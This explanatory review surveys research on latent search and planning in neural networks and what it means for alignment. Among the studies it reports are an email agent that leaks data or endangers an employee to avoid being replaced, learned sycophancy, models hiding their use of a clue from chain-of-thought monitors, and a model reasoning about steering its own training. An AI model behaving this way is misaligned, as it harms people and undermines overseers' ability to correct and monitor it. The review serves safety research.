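In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the activations of another Leela network into simpler features and traced which ones drove each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7 percent on average. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2 percent.

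Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. But a network that applied separate heuristics to each legal move could show the same pattern, so the low overlap alone isn't evidence of search.

In their main example, White could give checkmate in one move, but the network preferred a pawn capture, giving it a probability of 35.8 percent and the checkmate 28.8 percent. When the researchers switched off a feature that registered an irrelevant detail, one of White's own pawns, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 percent.

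#### When safe habits override look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues found that such failures are common. They read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. But the final layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87 percent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers made the network less sensitive to threats from the opponent, it recovered 71.7 percent of them.

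The training objective doesn't explain the failure, because on these puzzles the tree search that supplies the network's training targets would have put 93 percent of its weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never came up in training, so the network kept a habit that suits ordinary games. They also varied the compute per answer by changing how much tree search the full engine ran. With enough search, the engine found the lost moves again, but it would have needed less with the network's second-to-last layer.

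A network can therefore contain both look-ahead and heuristics, and how much it relies on each can change from one position to the next. Finding a search procedure in a network doesn't show that the procedure controls the output.

### Heuristics in arithmetic

Networks don't always learn a general algorithm for tasks that seem to call for one. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, a finding that Sandmann and colleagues contrast with the results on search. For example, one heuristic might give 3 as the last digit of 47 + 36, and another might narrow the sum to between 80 and 89. Together they give 83, although neither computes the full sum.

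The small networks that Nanda and colleagues examined learned an exact method for modular addition, probably in part because they trained on no other task. Huang and colleagues' networks needed far more parameters to learn the same kind of rule alongside a memorization task, and a language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its training data.

### Learning to search a graph

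In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) removed the data shortage by using a program to generate new graphs throughout training. They gave small transformers each graph as a list of one-way links between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a path to the goal.

Unlimited data didn't produce search by itself. In most random graphs, the network has to look only one or two links ahead to pick the right branch. A network trained on 883 million such examples did poorly on problems that required looking five links ahead, although its training data included some. The same six-layer design solved nearly every problem when trained on examples that required each lookahead distance equally often and offered no useful shortcuts. This fits Vendrov's view that search is most likely where a direct policy has few regularities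 to exploit.

To see how the successful networks worked, the researchers disturbed individual attention weights and followed the effects. For each point, the network keeps a set of other points reachable from that point. If point 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, the next layer adds 5 to the set for point 1. Merging sets in this way can double the distance covered in every layer. This is much the same idea as distance doubling in the maze example, and just as hard to classify as search or not search. A network trained to look up to 12 links ahead could also look 13 and 14 links ahead, but no further.

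Larger models didn't learn this more reliably. On graphs of up to 31 points, they reached a plateau sooner but weren't consistently better at getting past it. For a fixed model size, success was much rarer on larger graphs. When the models could explore the graph one visible step at a time, larger ones needed fewer examples but many more operations, so extra size would help a developer short of examples but hurt one short of compute. All these models were tiny by current standards, and the paper acknowledges that much larger ones might behave differently.

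#### Grids and chains

In those experiments, each graph was in the input. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, instead trained transformers to learn one fixed graph from examples. Given two points, the network had to answer whether a path led from one to the other.

In a grid whose links point only right or up, a path exists from one point to another when neither coordinate decreases, so comparing coordinates can replace search. Transformers learned grids of 50 to 800 points almost perfectly, and larger models did better. Roy and Saparov think the transformers learned something like these coordinates, but didn't inspect the networks to check.

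Separate chains of points were sometimes harder. With ten chains, test accuracy was about 60 percent for 50 points in total, about 80 percent for 100, and close to 100 percent for 200 or more. Longer chains provide far more examples of connected pairs. Ten chains of five points contain 100 such pairs, and ten chains of 20 contain 1,900. With too few examples, the networks fitted their training pairs almost perfectly but failed on new ones. In those cases, making the model larger raised the test loss.

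These runs repeated the same pairs thousands of times, so the failure on short chains looks like ordinary memorization from scarce data. But they don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because a larger graph also gives the network more to learn, and the number of passes changed with the graph's size.

### Latent planning in language models

A language model can plan openly by writing out its reasoning, or latently in its activations, where nobody can read the plan directly. Hanna and Ameisen call something latent planning only if the model represents a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it.

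In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". They compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Inside the largest model, features for the planned word raised the probability of the correct article, and switching them off made the model worse at the task. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features but used them less reliably. Strengthening those features fivefold corrected many of their mistakes.

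Planning further ahead was rare. Given the first line of a couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a second line that rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Altering features at the end of the first line often switched the model to a different rhyme. But the words it then wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so it had selected a rhyming sound without preparing the rest of the line for it. In ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes built a short phrase, such as "in the night", to reach a word the researchers had planted.

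The limit may not apply to stronger models. Hanna and Ameisen cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word in advance and wrote a line that led up to it.

#### Size is not enough

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters write rhyming couplets. In all three families, probes found more information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models. Only Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters relied on that information. Replacing its activations at the line break switched up to 63 percent of its second lines to a different rhyme. The same change had almost no effect on Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 32 billion, which kept using the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models plan their rhymes.

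Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after they have used up simpler ways to lower the loss. Pretraining also does little to encourage it. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the next input is still the "an" from the training text, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model does have to continue from its own earlier choices. That may help explain why a small Sokoban network learned to plan so early while much larger language models barely plan a line of verse.

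### The missing experiment on scarce data

The studies that look for plans have varied model size, training time and compute per answer, but hardly ever the supply of distinct examples.

| Study | What varied | Looked inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Training compute; compute per answer | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Mainly none; training compute for one mechanism | Yes |
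| Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Lin and colleagues, chess | None | Yes |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Compute per answer | Yes |
| Saparov and colleagues, graph search | Model size; graph size; type of training graph | Yes, but not across model sizes |
| Roy and Saparov, connectivity | Model size; graph size, and with it data and training compute | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen, language | Model size | Yes |
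| Ma and Rui, language | Model size and family | Yes |

In the language studies, larger models also used more compute per answer and probably more in training, so latent planning could have increased because of model size, compute per answer, or training compute.

No published study appears to vary the number of distinct examples at a fixed training budget and then look inside the networks for a plan. The closest, *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (2026), measures only success. It trained models to solve visual puzzles, including mazes, for 1,000 steps on between 800 and 6,400 examples. On one type of maze, success rose from 65.2 to 68.1 percent when the number of examples doubled from 800 to 1,600, then levelled off. At the batch size implied by the reported epochs, the models saw each example about 40 times in the smallest set and about five times in the largest, so heavy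 repetition did surprisingly little damage.

Two text-based studies also varied the training data. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) cut the number of training problems of each size from 500 to 5 without changing the model. On a block-stacking task, the model began to fail only at 100 problems or fewer, and with five it solved few of the larger problems. *Internalized Experience* (2026) changed the mix of problems while keeping the amount of training text almost constant. Models trained on problems of depth 2, 4 and 6 beat models trained only on depth 6 in ten of 13 domains. In the block-stacking domain, the scores were 77 percent with mixed depths and 35 percent with depth 6 alone. But the test covered all three depths, so part of the gap reflects practice on the shallower problems.

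Researchers could use the Sokoban methods to test how the number of distinct training levels affects search. They could train identical networks for the same number of moves on 100, 10,000 and a million distinct levels, then apply the same probes and interventions to each. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about task diversity, the route-extending machinery should weaken or disappear as the number of levels falls. If compression matters more, the machinery might survive even with few levels.

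The researchers would have to run these tests on levels that none of the networks had seen. On a familiar level, a network that had memorized the solution would also represent its future moves in its activations, and a probe would decode them as easily as moves the network had planned.

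## What the two shortages mean for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Developers can have plenty of text for teaching other things but few examples of the behavior they intend. Trillions of tokens teach a model grammar, facts and programming, but very few of them specify what it should do when honesty conflicts with a user's wishes.

The amount of missing information may be small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* finds that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes of information. If the same is true of values, a small dataset could be enough, provided it contains the right information.

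Suppose 1,024 sets of values are equally plausible, and all of them predict every one of the developer's examples. Identifying the right set takes 10 bits of information, and more examples of the same kind provide none. The answer to a question that splits the remaining candidates in half provides one bit, so ten such questions would be enough. The 10,000 mazes also can't distinguish a network that learned to reach the exit from one that learned to reach the top right corner, because the exit is in that corner in every maze.

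### One dataset, two sets of values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested what determines a model's values when the examples fit more than one set of values. They used chat transcripts expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from valuing either affordability or American culture.

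The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on synthetic documents discussing the first specification, and another copy on synthetic documents discussing the second. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the desired behaviour. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

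The copies generalized differently. The copy given the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy given the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies given the documents but no cheese examples showed these values less strongly.

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of the result:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | affordability) / P(data | America)

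Both values predict the cheese transcripts equally well, so the last fraction is 1, and adding more transcripts doesn't change the odds. The documents change the starting odds. If the developer instead adds a question about transport, and the chosen answer has a probability of 0.9 under affordability and 0.3 under America, the odds in favor of affordability triple. Five independent questions like it multiply the odds by 243. Gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but a similar formula predicted when Wurgaft and colleagues' networks would memorize.

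#### A test with higher stakes

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a realistic safety problem. A model acting as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler, each consisting of a single question and answer. Midtraining on a specification about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the midtraining, left the rate at 48 and 14 percent.

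With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to do equally well. The advantage was largest when examples were scarce. With enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero even without the documents. This fits the two-part code's prediction that any built-in preference matters less as data accumulate.

With a specification that listed only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules instead cut it to 12 percent.

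### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model that has learned a task well pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right of the training levels. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran right, often past the coin. Agents trained on mazes with cheese in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

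The agents had plenty of levels, because a program generated as many as the researchers wanted, but the coin's position didn't vary. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the levels made the failure much less common. Diverse tasks therefore help an agent learn the intended goal only if they vary in something that distinguishes that goal from the alternatives.

An agent could also store the few unusual mazes as exceptions. If 2 percent of 10,000 mazes have the exit somewhere else, storing those 200 routes at 120 bits each takes 24,000 bits. Changing the goal to the green square probably takes far fewer. But if only one maze is unusual, storing its route takes just 120 bits, and the agent could keep the wrong goal with one exception.

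#### Agreement learned from correct answers

Language models can learn an unintended disposition from data that contain no example of it. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model always agreed.

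The training improved the model's arithmetic, including on a related operation absent from the data. It also made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected if asked directly. This sycophancy was strongest in mathematics but spread to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

The researchers then tried to prevent such side effects with a small amount of alignment data, always less than a quarter of the training set. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep its behaviour on other subjects unchanged. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't help. Giving those examples more weight did help, but the model learned less of the medical task.

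A KL penalty, which increases the loss when the model changes the probabilities it gives to possible answers on the alignment examples, worked better. An ordinary example specifies only which answer to give, while the penalty also preserves how the original model ranked the alternatives, so the same few examples carry more information. Even so, every method traded some task performance for alignment.

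### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of what AI systems do, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions influence a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. One version used ordinary text, and another filtered out most discussion of AI. Two more added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems took either aligned or misaligned actions.

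The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short written scenarios. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each question drawn from articles, but none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
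| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect that carried over to questions without matching documents, while documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. The models all went through the same post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant). When a prompt then asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with documents about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems they read about.

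Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. A developer can therefore make up for a shortage of suitable text late in training, when doing so takes few resources.

#### Does the effect reach real tasks?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same kind of documents to train copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

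On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the copies trained on documents about aligned AI and misaligned AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without the documents. In agentic tests, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may make alignment more salient to the model, helping it learn good behaviour more efficiently later.

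Another suggestion is that 340 million tokens of documents weren't enough. That is about a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, but more than eight times what Li and colleagues used to change how an agent behaved. A likelier reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations of the behaviour the documents described. In their experiments, neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the effect of both together. OpenAI deliberately left out demonstrations of aligned behaviour, so little in its models' training connected the documents to the models' own actions. The models and tests also differed, so settling this would require adding demonstrations to OpenAI's set-up.

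Differences in the amount of data can confound comparisons between documents and demonstrations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents with demonstrations, in the form of question-and-answer pairs, for teaching compassion towards animals. The documents provided 5.12 million relevant tokens and the pairs 0.19 million, because training on the pairs counted only the answers. If the documents generalize better, the reason could be their format or that they provided 27 times as many relevant tokens.

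### Traits that travel in generated data

Synthetic text can stretch a limited supply of real text, but it can also carry traits of the model that wrote it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pass on its preference for a particular animal through data that never mentioned the animal, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

Their theory explains it by shared starting weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and that this changes its outputs on some unrelated inputs by JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. A student with the same original weights takes one step of gradient descent, of size s, to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. The step is sJᵀJΔ. Its dot product with the teacher's own change is

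s × ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = s × ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards it whenever the outputs differ, even though the inputs have nothing to do with animals. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect still occurs without shared weights but is much weaker. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them generate numbers, filtered the numbers, and trained students on them. They then counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

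| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and OLMo, another model family. Points are percentage points in the probability a model gives to the animal's name.

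Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in OLMo. Earlier experiments on chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

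Using a small dataset doesn't prevent a teacher model from passing its traits to a student. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 did. Filtering may not be enough either, because, as Zershaaneh Qureshi points out, unwanted traits could survive in subtle patterns after a developer removes the visibly bad outputs. Developers can reduce the risk by generating text with a model from a different family, though this introduces whatever faults that model has.

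### Would needing fewer examples help?

Researchers disagree about whether a more sample-efficient learner, meaning one that needs fewer examples, would also be easier to align. Optimists argue that because such a learner can correctly fill wide gaps between training examples, it should also behave as intended further outside its training data. Small datasets are also easier to check, since a team could discuss every demonstration in a set of 500 but not in a set of 500,000.

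The opposing view is that better generalization improves abilities by default but doesn't reliably improve values. Almost any training task rewards competence, even a badly designed one. But only accurate supervision rewards the intended values, and mistakes in it teach the wrong ones. If human raters prefer flattery to honesty, a more efficient learner will learn to flatter from fewer ratings.

Mistakes in ability also tend to become apparent. A network that misjudges a distance in a maze runs into a wall, and a capable enough system can use that to correct its estimate. But if a network has learned to seek the top right corner instead of the intended goal, reaching the corner gives it no reason to change its goal. On this view, a capable system will correct its factual errors but not its mistaken values, unless it already aims to have the values its developers intended.

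Azarbal and colleagues' arithmetic experiment supports the pessimists. The same training taught the model mathematical skill that carried over to new problems and a tendency to agree that carried over to new subjects. That tendency was consistent with every example, so a better learner would have had no reason to reject it. Li and colleagues' models became more sample-efficient and behaved better in unfamiliar situations, as the optimists would expect. But they improved because the documents stated which values the examples stood for, and the learning method stayed the same.

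Much of the disagreement is about why a model's values go wrong. A better learner helps if the examples are enough to identify the intended values but the model fails to learn them. If the examples fit several sets of values, a better learner reaches one of them sooner, but not necessarily the right one. Researchers could separate the two cases by using a data-efficient method, such as Kim and colleagues' ensembles, to fine-tune on two datasets of the same size, one that fits several sets of values and one that fits only the intended set. Optimists would expect an improvement on both datasets, while pessimists would expect one only on the second.

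### Written and unwritten reasoning

The compute shortage affects alignment mainly by changing where a model reasons. Models write down intermediate results when a problem is too hard for one pass through their layers, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets developers look for signs of a harmful plan before the model acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

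A limit on compute per token helps oversight because it makes a model write out more of its reasoning. Suppose a plan takes 10,000 sequential steps and each layer can do one. A model with 100 layers has to write at least about 100 tokens to finish the plan. If it runs its layers four times per token, 25 tokens are enough, and a monitor has much less to read. A limit on total compute per answer works against oversight, because it rewards short reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that training a model to reason only as long as the task requires can discard information that a monitor needs.

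#### Better prediction, less to read

Better pretraining also lets a model do more without written reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity (better prediction of text) could do more when they had to answer directly. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. They conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call their measures imperfect proxies. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the correlation with perplexity and urges every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

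This connects the two shortages. A developer short of text can use compute for stronger regularization, ensembles and rewritten documents, all of which lower perplexity. If the correlation holds for models trained this way, the same methods also increase what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. However, the correlation doesn't show that this unwritten reasoning is search. A model could answer without writing down steps because it stores more facts or has better heuristics. Ma and Rui found that large language models often contain information about an upcoming rhyme without using it to plan.

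Looped networks have caused particular concern because they add steps that are not written out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers put a decisive clue in each problem, told the model to conceal its use of the clue, and checked whether the written reasoning revealed it. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight, the share of answers that revealed it fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent in logic and from 40.8 to 23.6 percent in science. Other subjects showed weaker or different trends. Looped models were also not much harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth, so looping by itself doesn't make reasoning unreadable.

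#### Control over the written record

Monitoring also requires the written reasoning to be candid. Researchers measure how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning on request, because the same ability might let it hide a plan. OpenAI found in an earlier study that models had little of this control, and that they had less after more post-training and with longer reasoning. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The effect of post-training thus seems to depend on what it rewards. Developers short of human text use more model-generated data, so such data deserve particular caution.

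Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a post-training method that made reasoning substantially more informative in models whose reasoning had degraded, for example after training to shorten it. The method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models whose reasoning hadn't degraded. Because it works on what a model writes, it can't by itself ensure that the model writes down a plan formed inside the network.

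### Matching the remedy to the failure

A model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards may have memorized its training examples, learned the wrong general rule, or learned to search for ways to achieve an unintended objective. Each of these problems needs a different response.

| Failure | What the model learned | Test that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Stored responses to the alignment examples | New examples of the same kind | More distinct examples and fewer repeats |
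| Misgeneralized | A general rule other than the intended one | Cases where the two rules disagree | Examples of such cases, and training on the reasons for them |
| Mesa-optimizing | A search for ways to reach an unintended objective | Interventions on its internal plans | The same examples and reasons early on, then inspection and monitoring |

Azarbal and colleagues produced a clear case of memorizing in a toy experiment. They taught a model to assign colours to points according to a rule that depended on a trigger word, then fine-tuned it to swap the colours for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. When they added examples with a single word from another category, such as foods, the model got that word right but usually failed on other words in the category. With five words, accuracy rose across the category and sometimes in other categories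 too.

More data of the same kind can therefore fix a failure caused by memorization, while training for longer on the same few examples is likely to make it worse. When in-context learners trained for too long on too few tasks, they even lost a general method they had already learned.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix misgeneralization. Another million CoinRun levels with the coin on the right would have taught the agents to run to the right more reliably. To choose data that would fix it, the developer has to think of the rival rule first, which is hard when the data look harmless, as the arithmetic problems did to anyone who checked only whether the answers were correct. Explaining the intended values can help when the developer hasn't thought of every rival rule, because it favours the intended rule before any example tests it.

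Huang and colleagues found that narrow networks drop rare tasks in favour of common ones. If the examples that separate two rules are rare, a small, compute-limited model may therefore fail to learn from them, even though the developer included them. Spreading such examples evenly through training, or making them more common, should help.

#### When the model searches

Mesa-optimizing failures overlap with misgeneralized ones, as when a network plans a route to the wrong corner. Search makes the failure more serious because the network can find new ways to reach its objective in situations that were absent from training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons. When a model searches, its good behaviour is only weak evidence that this condition is met.

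If such a model doesn't take its own training into account, examples that separate the objectives can still correct it. They are much less reliable against the deceptive model that Christiano and Hubinger worried about, which would give the right answers anyway. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes an existing model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its outputs to be left out of training. Neither is evidence of a hidden objective, and developers may want a model to avoid behaviour that shouldn't be reinforced. But a model with a hidden objective could use the same kind of reasoning to protect it.

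Developers then need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's choice of answer. The model's written reasoning provides some of this evidence, as long as the model has to write its plans down. If it can plan without writing, researchers would have to find the plan in its activations and change it, as Bush and colleagues did with a network that plays Sokoban. Their work relied on the network's memory being laid out like the game board, and nobody has an equally clear map of the objectives in a large language model.
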